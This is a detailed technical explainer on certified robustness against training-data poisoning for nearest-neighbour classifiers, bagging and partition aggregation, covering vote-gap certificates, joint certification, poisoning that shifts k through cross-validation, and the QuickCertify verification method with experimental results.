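In partition aggregation, a modified example can change twice as many votes as an inserted one. The hash depends on the example's content, so modifying an example can move it to a different partition. One partition then loses an example and another gains one, and the two models trained on them may both change their votes. Each changed vote can shrink the gap by two, so a single modification can shrink it by four.

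In kNN the training examples themselves vote, so modifying one shrinks the vote gap by at most two. The largest possible certificate is therefore about k/2, compared with only about ζ/4 for partition aggregation.

Levine and Feizi count a modification as one removal plus one insertion. Their median tolerance of 509 insertions or removals on MNIST therefore corresponds to 254 modified examples, and their median of 9 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 4.

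Partition aggregation would need about 10,000 partitions to match kNN's limit of 2,499 at k = 5,000. On MNIST, each partition would then hold about six images, so no model could be trained on all ten digits.

Assigning examples by their position in the training set, rather than by their content, would solve this problem because a modified example would stay in its partition. But it would create a worse one, since inserting one example at the start of the list would move every later example to a different partition and might change all the models.

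If the attacker can only insert or only remove examples, each change affects one model, and partition aggregation has the same limit as kNN for the same number of voters.

### The comparison at equal clean accuracy

A defence can appear more robust simply because its settings sacrifice more clean accuracy. To avoid this, Jia and colleagues kept k at 5,000 and adjusted the other methods until they all had similar clean accuracy. For rNN this gave r = 4 on MNIST and r = 21 on CIFAR-10. The settings for bagging and partition aggregation appear below with kNN's, along with the limits that follow from them:

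| Dataset | Method | Setting | Training examples per voter | Share of votes that one modification can change | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | kNN | k = 5,000 | 1 | 1/5,000 | 2,499 |
| MNIST | Bagging | ξ = 20 | 20 | 1/3,000 | 2,043 |
| MNIST | Partition aggregation | ζ = 2,500 | 24 | 1/1,250 | 624 |
| CIFAR-10 | kNN | k = 5,000 | 1 | 1/5,000 | 2,499 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bagging | ξ = 300 | 300 | 1/167 | 115 |
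| CIFAR-10 | Partition aggregation | ζ = 500 | 100 | 1/250 | 124 |

The limits assume a unanimous vote and no advantage from the tie rule. The bagging values are slightly too high for the actual experiment because they leave out the uncertainty from using only 1,000 models.

The difference between the datasets comes mainly from the number of examples each voter needs. Photographs are harder to classify than digits, so on CIFAR-10 each trained model needs 100 or 300 images to match kNN's clean accuracy, and so one poisoned image can affect a larger share of the vote. In kNN, each voter is a single example on both datasets.

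kNN also requires the smallest lead in votes on both datasets. To withstand 100 modified examples on CIFAR-10, an input needs a lead of 4% of the votes with kNN, 80% with partition aggregation and 90% with bagging. To withstand 500 on MNIST, it needs 20% with kNN, 31% with bagging and 80% with partition aggregation. These percentages alone do not determine certified accuracy, because the leads that inputs actually have also differ between the methods.

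Jia and colleagues report that kNN and rNN both outperformed bagging and partition aggregation. They say this is because a poisoned example corrupts only one voter in their methods but several in the others, and because rNN also gains from certifying several inputs together. For bagging, the first reason fits CIFAR-10 better than MNIST. With 1,000 subsamples of 300 images, each CIFAR-10 image appears in six subsamples on average. With 1,000 subsamples of 20, each MNIST image appears in an average of only 0.33 subsamples, though this is still a larger share of bagging's 1,000 votes than one vote is of kNN's 5,000.

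### The size of the lead

In the one case for which the paper gives exact figures, MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples, the certified accuracy of rNN with r = 4 was "22.9% and 40.8% higher" than bagging and partition aggregation, respectively. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentage points or relative differences.

With 2,500 partitions, partition aggregation cannot certify any input against more than 625 modifications, even with the tie rule, so its certified accuracy at 1,000 modifications is zero. A relative improvement over zero is undefined, so the reported improvements must be in percentage points. This puts the certified accuracy of rNN at 40.8% and that of bagging at 17.9%.

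Some of rNN's lead comes from joint certification, to which the paper attributes an improvement of 15.1%. If that is also in percentage points, rNN would reach 25.7% without joint certification, 7.8 points above bagging. The text gives no corresponding figure for kNN, which cannot use joint certification, but reports that rNN did better than kNN at large poisoning sizes.

The lead over bagging also changed between versions of the paper. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020), an earlier version, reported a lead of 33.5%. The lead over partition aggregation was 40.8% in both versions, so bagging's certified accuracy must have been 7.3% in the earlier version, compared with 17.9% in the published one. This increase in bagging's accuracy alone reduced the lead by more than 10 points.

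The comparison also covers only one level of clean accuracy on each dataset, and on CIFAR-10 that level was probably low. Levine and Feizi's partition aggregation classified 55.65% of test images correctly with 250 partitions and 44.52% with 1,000. If the comparison used similar models, all its methods classified only about half the test images correctly. A defender who needs 70% clean accuracy could use partition aggregation with 50 partitions, but the comparison does not show whether kNN on HOG features could reach 70% at any k, or how much robustness it would certify at that accuracy.

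On MNIST, bagging certified 91.1% of test digits at a poisoning size of 100, whereas kNN kept about 80% correct in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The two experiments did not match clean accuracy, so their results cannot be used to rank the two methods. The results do show that kNN's advantage depends on the settings.

### Later defences

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition aggregation by using each partition to train several models instead of one. Each model trains on more data, and a fixed pattern limits which models a poisoned example can affect.

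*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on such improvements. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learning method needs 100 clean examples to classify an input correctly. Under the conjecture, no defence trained on 10,000 examples can withstand more than some constant multiple of 10,000/100 poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as they train their models with the most data-efficient learner.

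The lead of the nearest-neighbour methods in 2022 is consistent with the conjecture, because a constant factor can still be large in practice. The networks in the comparison may also have been less data-efficient than networks can be, and Levine and Feizi's results suggest that they were. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, features learned from unlabelled images raised the accuracy of a single model from 23.20% to 75.83%.

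Other recent methods certify a single trained model instead of a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on how far poisoned data can change a model during training. On MNIST with changed labels, it computes its guarantees in a few seconds, whereas partition aggregation with 3,000 models takes about 20 hours, but partition aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every scenario tested.

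*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of any single example. The paper improves on an earlier analysis of such models and compares them with partition aggregation, using 100 to 200 partitions on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Even with 200 partitions, partition aggregation can certify at most 100 insertions or removals, so this comparison covers much smaller attacks than the 1,000 modifications in the MNIST test.

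Rose and Oprea combine bagging with random noise in the features and labels, which helps against attackers who can alter each example only slightly. Their framework includes the original bagging certificate as a special case. Jia and colleagues proved in the bagging paper that, against attackers who can change examples arbitrarily, this certificate is the largest possible without assumptions about how the models learn. Any further gain against these attackers must come from more accurate models or from such assumptions.

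Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) test a direct competitor to the nearest-neighbour certificate in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*. They report higher clean and certified accuracy for their method than for kNN or partition aggregation, but for small labelled sets and with features from pre-trained models. In one test with five classes and ten labelled images per class, their method had a clean accuracy of 98%, compared with 80% for kNN.

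For large training sets, the 2025 and 2026 comparisons described here use bagging, partition aggregation or other trained models as baselines and do not include kNN. The evidence that kNN and rNN do better than bagging and partition aggregation on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets therefore still comes only from the experiments of Jia and colleagues.

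## Varying the radius, and certifying several inputs together

In rNN, the number of votes depends on how densely the training examples lie around each input. The same r can therefore give a large certificate to an input in a dense region but only two or three votes, or none, to an isolated one.

### Dense and sparse regions

The clusters from the worked example show when a fixed radius helps. They again hold 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples, with an equal share of the test inputs at the centre of each. Suppose now that there are two features and that every cluster evenly fills a disc of radius 1. The other class begins just outside, at a density of 100 examples per disc of that size. The number of voters grows with the area, so r = 0.5 takes in about a quarter of each cluster, while r = 1.2 takes in the whole cluster and 44 examples of the other class. If ties go against the winner, the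 results are:

| r | CA(0) | CA(10) | CA(50) | CA(200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With r = 1, rNN matches the best kNN result in each column of the earlier table. No single k can do this, because k must be below 20 to label the clusters of 10 correctly and at least 21 to certify anything at e = 10.

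rNN does so well here because every cluster ends at the same distance from its test input. If the density were the same everywhere and the clusters differed in width, one radius would take in about the same number of examples around every input. rNN would then make the same mistakes as kNN with that number as k, and earn the same certificates.

A fixed radius does worse than a fixed k when the small classes are also scattered. If ten examples are spread over a disc of radius 10, an average of 0.1 of them lie within distance 1 of the centre. Most inputs from such a class would get no votes from rNN with r = 1, whereas kNN with k = 9 would label them correctly.

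### Empty neighbourhoods

If no training example lies within r of the input, all the labels tie at zero votes. Jia and colleagues break ties in favour of the highest-numbered label, which is label 10 in their experiments. That prediction may be right by chance and so count towards clean accuracy, but its certificate is zero, because one planted example with any other label would change it.

Other software handles inputs with no neighbours differently. The rNN classifier in scikit-learn raises an error by default, but the user can instead choose a fixed label or the most frequent label in the training set. The last option lets an attacker change many predictions at once. On CIFAR-10, where every class has 5,000 training images, inserting a single image anywhere would make its label the most frequent, and every input with no neighbours would receive that label.

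### The units of r

By default, Jia and colleagues used r = 4 on MNIST and r = 20 on CIFAR-10, though they raised the CIFAR-10 value to 21 for the comparison at equal clean accuracy. They chose different values because the datasets differ in their number of features. ℓ1 distance sums the differences over all features, so a typical difference of 0.05 per feature gives a distance of 4 with 80 features and 20 with 400.

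The meaning of a value of r therefore depends on the features and the distance measure. Multiplying every feature by ten would require an r ten times as large, but no change in k. Switching from ℓ1 to Euclidean distance would also require a new r. When Jia and colleagues changed to features from a pre-trained network, they kept k at 5,000 but had to search for r again.

Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, warn that a poor choice of features or distance can make prediction impossible. They recommend looking at the neighbours of misclassified validation inputs, which often reveals the problem. For rNN, both the number of neighbours and their labels are worth checking.

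### The measured effect of r

Jia and colleagues tested r = 3, 3.5 and 4 on MNIST and r = 18, 20 and 22 on CIFAR-10. As with k, a smaller r gave higher clean accuracy, but certified accuracy fell faster as the poisoning size grew. They report the same pattern for backdoor attacks.

From its lowest to its highest tested value, r rises by only 33% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10, while k increases fivefold. The tests of r may still have covered as wide a range of neighbourhood sizes as the tests of k, because the number of voters grows much faster than r. If the data spread evenly in d directions, multiplying r by c multiplies the number of voters by c^d. With six directions, going from r = 3 to r = 4 gives 5.6 times as many voters, and with eight, going from 18 to 22 gives 5 times as many. This faster growth also means that r needs finer adjustment than k.

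Clean accuracy peaks at an intermediate r. If r is so small that every neighbourhood is empty, the classifier gives every image label 10, which is right for one CIFAR-10 image in ten. If r is large enough for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to vote, each class gets 5,000 votes and the tie rule again picks label 10. The smallest of the three radii tested gave the highest clean accuracy, so the peak probably lies below 3.5 on MNIST and below 20 on CIFAR-10.

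### What each kind of change costs the attacker

rNN has no fixed number of voters, so an insertion pushes no voter out and a removal brings none in. Either one shrinks the vote gap g by at most one, and a modification shrinks it by at most two. After i insertions, j removals and q modifications, the gap is at least g − i − j − 2q. The label is therefore safe whenever

i + j + 2q < g + t

where t is 1 if the tie rule favours the winner and 0 if it does not. This gives a separate certificate for each threat model:

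| Attacker can | Certificate | For g = 21, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| only insert | g + t − 1 | 20 |
| only remove | g + t − 1 | 20 |
| only modify | ⌈(g + t) / 2⌉ − 1 | 10 |
| do all three | ⌈(g + t) / 2⌉ − 1 | 10 |

A gap of 21 also withstands mixtures, such as 8 insertions, 4 removals and 4 modifications, which together shrink it by at most 20.

The last two certificates are equal because a poisoning size of e permits e insertions and e removals at the same time. Gao and colleagues define an attacker who removes up to e examples and then adds up to e, and they note that an attacker who replaces e examples is essentially as powerful. Restricting the attacker to changing labels does not improve the certificate for rNN, because relabelling a voter already shrinks the gap by two.

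The removal certificate has one exception. If every vote is for the highest-numbered label, no number of removals can change the prediction, because the tie rule returns that label when the neighbourhood is empty.

How rNN compares with kNN depends on the attacker. In the pure cluster of 200 examples, kNN with k = 101 tolerates 50 insertions or 149 removals. An rNN classifier whose radius covers the same 101 examples tolerates 100 of either. It tolerates more insertions because they do not displace existing voters, and fewer removals because no other cluster members replace the lost voters. Against an attacker who can make any kind of change, both have a certificate of 50.

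### Two inputs, one attack

Lai and colleagues explain that individual certification lets the attacker choose a different poisoned training set for each test input, whereas a real attacker has to choose one for all of them. Joint certification uses the same threat model but accounts for this restriction.

Jia and colleagues prove a joint guarantee for groups of rNN inputs with different predicted labels. Consider three classes and two inputs, at 0 and 1 on a line. Eight training examples labelled 1 lie between −0.9 and −0.6, eight labelled 2 lie between 1.6 and 1.9, and three labelled 3 lie at 0.5. With r = 1, the input at 0 gets eight votes for label 1 and three for label 3, and the input at 1 gets eight for label 2 and three for label 3. Both predictions are correct, each with a gap of five votes. Ties go to label 3.

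Each input has a certificate of 2, so individual certification gives a bound of zero at e = 3. With this budget, the attacker can make up to three insertions and three removals. The most harmful insertions are three examples labelled 3 at 0.5, which count against both predictions and bring both votes to 8–6. The attacker must also remove two examples labelled 1 to flip the first prediction and two labelled 2 to flip the second. Flipping both takes four removals, but only three are available, so at least one prediction stays correct and certified accuracy at e = 3 is at least 1/2.

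The argument applies only when the inputs have different predicted labels. A removed example has only one label, so it can take a vote from the winner at no more than one of the inputs. If both inputs had the same predicted label, a single removal might take a vote from the winner at both.

For a larger group, the proof lets the attacker's e insertions count in full against every input. Flipping a correctly classified input then takes at least

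g + t − e

removals, or none if this number is negative. The attacker does best to start with the inputs that need the fewest removals and continue until the e removals run out. The inputs left over, as a share of the group, give the lower bound on certified accuracy. Inputs that the classifier mislabels without an attack count as lost from the start.

The guarantee does not identify which predictions remain correct, so in the example the defender knows only that one of the two does. Joint certification is therefore more useful for assessing accuracy on a whole test set than for deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

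### Why the proof fails for kNN

With k = 11, kNN uses the same voters as rNN did in the example. The attacker again plants three examples labelled 3 at 0.5. These are closer to both inputs than the examples labelled 1 and 2, so they replace the three farthest voters in each neighbourhood, which have label 1 around the first input and label 2 around the second. Both votes go from 8–3 to 5–6. The attacker therefore flips both predictions with three insertions and no removals, and certified accuracy at e = 3 is zero.

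The proof for rNN relies on the winner losing votes only when the attacker removes or modifies its voters. In kNN, an insertion can also remove one of the winner's votes, and can do so at many inputs at once. Jia and colleagues say this is why kNN does not support their joint certification.

The counterexample rules out this theorem for kNN, but not every joint guarantee. If two inputs were too far apart for any planted example to enter both neighbourhoods, the attacker would still have to divide the insertions between them.

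### How much a group can gain

With ten classes, a group can contain up to ten inputs. Suppose that all ten are correctly classified, have the same gap and get no help from the tie rule. At e = 1,000 the bounds are:

| Gap of each input | Removals needed to flip one | Inputs the attacker can flip | Individual bound | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 | 1,001 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 90% |
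| 1,500 | 500 | 2 | 0% | 80% |
| 1,200 | 200 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1,101 | 101 | 9 | 0% | 10% |
| 1,050 | 50 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

Individual certification drops from 100% to zero when the gap shrinks by a single vote, from 2,001 to 2,000, whereas joint certification declines gradually. The joint bound is always at least as high as the individual one, because changing the prediction for an input with a certificate of at least e takes more than e removals, whichever inputs it is grouped with.

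The joint bound is still pessimistic in two ways. First, it gives the attacker the full e changes against each group, and a test set of 10,000 inputs in ten classes makes at least 1,000 groups. Second, it ignores distances within a group. If the two inputs on the line were 100 apart, with the same votes as before, no training example could vote on both. Flipping both predictions would require shrinking the two gaps by a total of 10. Each change can shrink that total by at most 2, so the attacker would need five changes. At e = 4 one prediction must therefore survive, but the theorem certifies neither, because after four insertions each input needs only one removal.

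### Dividing the test set into groups

The guarantee holds for any division of the test set into groups with different predicted labels, and some divisions give better bounds than others. The simplest method is to form the groups at random. Jia and colleagues propose another, ISLAND (short for isolation and division), which first sorts the test inputs into three sets for a given e:

- Inputs that no group can save. The classifier mislabels them without an attack, or e insertions alone are enough to flip them (g + t ≤ e).
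- Inputs that individual certification already covers (g + t > 2e).
- The remaining inputs, for which g + t is above e but no more than 2e.

ISLAND puts each input from the first two sets in its own group, because the input's outcome is the same in any group and it would only take up a place in a shared group. From the third set, ISLAND forms the first group by taking the input with the largest gap for each predicted label. It repeats this step until no inputs are left.

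Suppose e = 1,000 and the third set contains four inputs, two for each of two labels. For each label, one input takes 900 removals to flip and the other takes 100. ISLAND groups the two strong inputs together. The attacker can flip only one of the strong inputs but both weak ones, so one input in four survives. If each strong input were paired with a weak one, none would survive, because flipping both inputs in a pair takes exactly 1,000 removals.

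ISLAND does not always find the best division. If the weak inputs needed 200 removals instead of 100, each mixed pair would need 1,100 and would keep its strong input. Mixed pairs would then certify two of the four inputs, while ISLAND would still certify only one. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ISLAND gave better bounds than random grouping. Jia and colleagues list better grouping methods as future work.

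### The measured gain from joint certification

On MNIST with r = 4 and 1,000 poisoned examples, joint certification raised rNN's certified accuracy by 15.1% (probably percentage points).

All of that gain comes from ISLAND's third set. For any input in this set, e removals are enough to change the prediction, so at least one input in each group is lost. Each group has at most ten inputs, so joint certification can save at most nine-tenths of the set. The third set must therefore have included at least 16.8% of the test digits, all with vote gaps of roughly 1,000 to 2,000.

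The gain from joint certification comes entirely from proving a tighter lower bound on accuracy under attack. The radius, the voters and the predictions were the same with and without joint certification, so the lowest accuracy an attacker could cause was also the same. Changing r, by contrast, changes which neighbours vote, and therefore the lowest accuracy an attacker could cause.

The radius affects how much joint certification can add. At e = 1,000, an input with fewer than 1,000 voters cannot have a gap large enough for the third set, so joint certification cannot help it. Increasing r can bring such inputs into the set, and can also widen the gaps of inputs already in it enough that they can be certified individually.

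rNN had higher certified accuracy than kNN at large poisoning sizes, a difference that Jia and colleagues attribute to joint certification. The result is therefore not evidence that a fixed radius makes a classifier more robust than a fixed number of neighbours does.

The comparison with bagging has the same problem, because only rNN was certified jointly. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed that bagging can be too. They treat the attack as an optimisation problem and calculate the largest number of predictions that an attacker with a given budget can change at once. This works even when inputs share a predicted label. An exact solution is impractical for a large test set, so they split the set into smaller groups and solve each separately. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take much more computation, and groups of one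 reproduce the individual certificates. On four datasets, joint certification gave much stronger guarantees for bagging than individual certification, so rNN's lead at 1,000 poisoned MNIST examples might be much smaller if both methods used it.

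## Choosing k by cross-validation when the training data may be poisoned

The kNN certificates described so far treat k as fixed. But software usually chooses k by trying many values on the training data, so an attacker who poisons that data may also influence the choice.

### How cross-validation works

The standard method is p-fold cross-validation. The software divides the training set at random into p groups of roughly equal size. It sets one group aside, classifies each example in it by a vote among its k nearest neighbours in the other groups, and records the error rate. It does the same for every other group and averages the p error rates. It repeats this for every candidate k and chooses the one with the lowest average error.

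Choosing k by cross-validation takes much longer than classifying a new input. Li and colleagues say that it may take 30 minutes on MNIST, while a prediction takes less than a minute.

### Poison that never votes

Poisoned examples can affect a prediction directly, by changing which neighbours vote on an input, or indirectly, by changing the k that cross-validation selects. Li and colleagues illustrate the indirect effect with a poisoned example that lies outside the input's three nearest neighbours but raises the selected k from 3 to 5. Two more neighbours then vote, which changes the predicted label.

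The same thing can happen to the mail filter, which classified the new message as spam with k = 3 and as legitimate with k = 5. Suppose the store holds 1,000 messages, and cross-validation finds 50 errors with k = 3 and 51 with k = 5. A spammer plants one message in the store, far from the new message. For two of the stored messages near the planted one, the three-neighbour vote changes from 2–1 for the correct label to 1–2, which adds two errors for k = 3. Their five-neighbour vote only changes from 4–1 to 3–2, so k = 5 still classifies them correctly. If cross-validation classifies the planted message the same way with both values of k, k = 3 now has one more error than k = 5. The filter switches to k = 5 and lets the spam through, although the new message's five nearest neighbours are the same as before.

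The attack worked because the two error counts were close. If the classifier had made 80 errors with k = 5, the spammer would have had to shift the difference between the counts by 31 instead of 2. But a change in k applies to every input, not only to those near a planted neighbour.

### What a fixed-k certificate leaves out

Jia and colleagues count only the voters around the input. Li and colleagues call this unsound because it ignores indirect influence, and they are right about any classifier that chooses k on poisoned data. In the pure cluster of 200 examples, the input has a certificate of 50 at k = 101 but gets the wrong label at k = 401, so the certificate does not protect it from an attacker who can move k from 101 to 401.

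The theorem itself still holds whenever the defender settles k in advance or chooses it on trusted data.

A defender who has to choose k using possibly poisoned data can still use the theorem by applying it to every candidate k. If all the candidates give the same label, each with a certificate of at least e, then the attacker cannot change the label by influencing which candidate is selected. Ties aside, this requires every candidate to be at least 2e + 1, but lists of candidates often start at k = 1. Li and colleagues can include k = 1 because they ask a different question.

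### Certifying the data at hand

Like the removal test in the worked example, their method starts from data that may already contain planted examples and tests whether removing them could change the label. Unlike that test, it chooses k again after each deletion. They define a prediction as robust if no deletion of up to e examples changes the label, a definition that *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) introduced for decision trees.

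With k fixed at 1, a prediction is robust in this sense if the e + 1 nearest neighbours all have the same label. Suppose e = 2 and the three training messages nearest to a new message are all spam. After any two deletions, the nearest remaining message is still spam, so the prediction does not change.

A single planted message can still flip a one-neighbour vote on clean data. Deleting that message would restore the original label, so the removal test does not certify the wrong one. The attacker can cause errors and prevent certification, but cannot get a wrong label certified if the clean data would have given the right one.

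*Training-Time Attacks against K-nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld) proves that finding the most damaging insertion attack on kNN is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This hardness offers little protection to a single known input at k = 1, because the attacker only has to place one example on top of it.

The removal test covers only attackers who insert examples. Suppose the nearest message in the clean store is legitimate, the next three are spam, and the attacker removes the legitimate one. The defender sees three spam messages and certifies the spam label for e = 2 at k = 1, although the clean data would have given the opposite label. Modifying the legitimate message could have the same effect, because deleting a modified example does not restore the original. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang,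 2023) presents a separate certification method for changed labels. The method assumes that past bias led to systematic mislabelling of people from a protected minority group, and it certifies whether the classifier's result for an input is still fair.

### QuickCertify

Testing every deletion would take far too long, so Li and colleagues begin with a quick check, QuickCertify. For each candidate k:

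1. Find the winning label among the k nearest neighbours.
2. Take the k + e nearest neighbours and remove e examples with that label.
3. Check that the same label still wins among those left.

If the label survives at every candidate, and all the candidates have the same winner, the prediction is robust. Otherwise QuickCertify leaves it undecided.

The check needs k + e neighbours because each deletion near the input can bring in one example from farther out, so no example beyond the nearest k + e can vote. The worst case is removing only examples of the winning class, since deleting a rival class's example would help the winner.

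Here are four made-up inputs, with k = 1 and k = 3 as the only candidates and e = 2. S stands for spam and L for legitimate, and the votes are given as spam to legitimate:

| Five nearest labels, in order | k = 1, before and after | k = 3, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S S S S S | 1–0, then 1–0 | 3–0, then 3–0 | certified |
| S S S S L | 1–0, then 1–0 | 3–0, then 2–1 | certified |
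| S S S L L | 1–0, then 1–0 | 3–0, then 1–2 | undecided |
| S L L S S | 1–0, then 0–1 | 1–2, then 3–0 | undecided |

In the third row, all three voters agree at k = 3, but removing two of them brings in two legitimate messages. In the last row, the two candidates disagree even without a deletion, so changing k alone could flip the label.

QuickCertify usually takes less than a second, even on large datasets, partly because it skips cross-validation. It also works with label counts instead of individual examples. With three neighbours labelled a, a and b, there are six ways to delete one or two examples, but only four combinations of deleted labels. This reduction grows quickly with the number of neighbours.

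For any single k, the check is exact. When the winner has at least e examples among the k + e nearest, removing e of those examples leaves exactly the k voters that kNN would use after that deletion. QuickCertify is conservative only because it requires agreement at every candidate k, including values that cross-validation would never select. In the pure cluster of 200 examples, it certifies the input up to e = 149 if the odd candidates run from 1 to 101. If they run to 401, it certifies nothing, because k = 401 gives the wrong label.

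*Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (2022) presents an earlier method by the same researchers, also explained in their slides, *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*. This method first shortens the list of candidates. For each candidate k, it checks which training examples could switch between correctly and wrongly classified in cross-validation if up to e examples were missing, which gives an upper and a lower limit on the error of that k. Suppose the error for k = 5 must lie between 5% and 8%, and the error for k = 1 between 10% and 13%. Removing up to e examples then cannot make k = 1 the best choice, so the method drops it. It certifies an input if all the remaining candidates keep the same label.

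### Searching for a violation

When QuickCertify leaves an input undecided, the 2023 method searches for a deletion that changes the label. If it finds one, it reports the prediction as falsified and gives the deleted examples as evidence. If it rules out every possible deletion, it certifies the prediction. If it runs out of time, the prediction stays undecided.

To narrow the search, the method calculates, for each candidate k, the smallest number of deletions near the input needed to change the winner. In the third row of the table, one deletion at k = 3 leaves a vote of 2–1 for spam, and two leave 1–2, so the minimum is two. At k = 1 the minimum is at least three, which exceeds e. Changing the label therefore requires deleting two of the five nearest messages. There are ten ways to do that, compared with 500,500 ways to delete one or two messages from a store of 1,000.

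The method uses binary search to find the smallest number of deletions that can change the winner, halving the range of possible values at each step. This works because any larger number of deletions can also change the winner. For e = 180, the search takes 8 checks instead of 180.

Each of the ten deletions still needs a full test, because removing two messages may also change the k that cross-validation selects. If the software selects k = 3 after two of the three spam messages are removed, the label flips and the prediction is falsified. If it selects k = 1 after each of the ten deletions, the label never changes and the method certifies the prediction.

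The narrowing fails when some candidate k already gives a different label without any deletion near the input. This happens in the mail filter after the spammer's attack. The filter uses k = 5 and labels the new message legitimate, but k = 3 would label it spam. Deleting any message in the store might move k back to 3, so the search would have to go through the store until it reached the planted message, whose removal changes k to 3 and the label to spam.

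### Updating cross-validation

Rerunning cross-validation after every deletion would make the search impractical, so Li and colleagues run it in full only once. For each candidate k, they store a list of the training examples misclassified with that k and update the lists after each deletion.

Most entries stay the same because a deletion can change how cross-validation classifies a remaining example only if one of the deleted examples was among its nearest neighbours, counted up to the largest candidate k. The method first finds the examples that meet this condition, then uses QuickCertify to exclude those whose classification cannot change. It reclassifies only the rest, corrects the lists and selects k again from the new error rates. In the mail filter, deleting the planted message would mean rechecking only the messages around it.

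The update keeps the remaining examples in their original groups. A new random division could lead to a different k even without poison, so a result that depends on cross-validation applies only to the division used. QuickCertify's results do not have this limitation, because they cover every candidate k.

### Results on six datasets

Li and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and four smaller datasets: Iris (flower measurements), Digits (small images of handwritten digits), HAR (human activity recorded by smartphones) and Letter (letter recognition). They used 10-fold cross-validation to choose k from values between 1 and a tenth of the training set size, or up to 6,000 on MNIST. They poisoned each training set by adding a random number of copies of existing examples, at most e, with random changes to their features and labels.

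On Iris at e = 2, the new method and an exhaustive search both certified 14 of the 15 test inputs and falsified the other one. The exhaustive search took an average of 3,086 seconds per input, and the new method took 5. On Digits, the exhaustive search was too slow even at e = 1. It falsified one of 180 inputs and left the rest undecided after about two hours each. The new method falsified one and certified the other 179, taking an average of 3 seconds per input.

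At larger values of e, the results were:

| Dataset | Classes | e | e as a share of an average class | Certified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 3 | 7% | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Digits | 10 | 16 | 10% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% |
| HAR | 6 | 97 | 6% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% |
| Letter | 26 | 190 | 26% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 10 | 180 | 3% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
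| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 150 | 3% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% |

Falsifying a prediction shows only that its label depends on some group of at most e training examples. The prediction may still be correct, and those examples may be clean. For the 64% of CIFAR-10 predictions that were falsified, a defender who suspects up to 150 planted images cannot tell whether the clean data would have given the same label.

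The figure for Letter is probably low because the dataset has many classes. An e of 190 is only 1% of the training set, but the average letter has 731 training examples, so the deletions can remove a quarter of one class. At k = 1, the predicted label is guaranteed not to change only if the 191 nearest neighbours are all the same letter.

The same condition makes the MNIST result look strong. All of the 75.0% certified at e = 180 came from QuickCertify. If the candidates included k = 1, as the stated range implies, then the 181 nearest neighbours of each of these test digits all had the same label. On CIFAR-10, the same would have to be true of the 151 nearest neighbours for a third of the photographs. That would be surprising, so the list of candidates may have left out the smallest values of k.

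Li and colleagues ran their experiments on a single processor thread, and the search took an average of 558 seconds per input on CIFAR-10. At that speed, all 10,000 test images would take about 65 days.

### How much indirect influence mattered

Li and colleagues do not report how many of the falsified labels changed because k changed. They say that the search never encountered a candidate k that gave a different label without any deletion near the input. Taken literally, this means that every flip in the search would have needed at least one deletion among the nearby examples, whereas in the mail filter a change in k alone flipped the label.

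That statement is hard to reconcile with the wide range of candidate values of k. Jia and colleagues found that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as k rose from 1,000 to 5,000, so some images must get different labels at different values of k. Whether or not the statement is accurate, the experiments show that a defender can allow for an attacker changing k and still certify many predictions. They do not measure how much the attacker gains from being able to change it.

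### Comparison with earlier methods

Li and colleagues compared their 2023 method with their 2022 method and with the fixed-k certificate of Jia and colleagues. Neither of the earlier methods can falsify a prediction, so every input they do not certify remains undecided. The share that the 2022 method certified follows by subtraction:

| Dataset | Undecided, Jia and colleagues | Undecided, 2022 method | Certified, 2022 method | Certified, 2023 method |
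|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100% | 26.7% | 73.3% | 86.6% |
| Digits | 100% | 19.4% | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| HAR | 100% | 28.3% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Letter | 100% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| MNIST | 38.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 64.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the 2022 method left 64% of cases undecided and the 2023 method left none, but both certified the same share. The 2023 method improved only by proving that more predictions were not robust. The same is true or nearly true of every dataset except Iris, which has only 15 test inputs. At e = 2 on Iris, the 2022 method certified 13 inputs and the 2023 method certified 14.

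The 2022 method took about a second per input and certified nearly everything that could be certified, so a defender who only wants to know which predictions to trust gains little from the search. The search is useful for finding out why a prediction failed, because it identifies a specific group of training examples to inspect.

The figures for Jia and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their certificate also covers attackers who remove or modify examples, so it has to be more conservative than a test that covers only deletions from the observed data.

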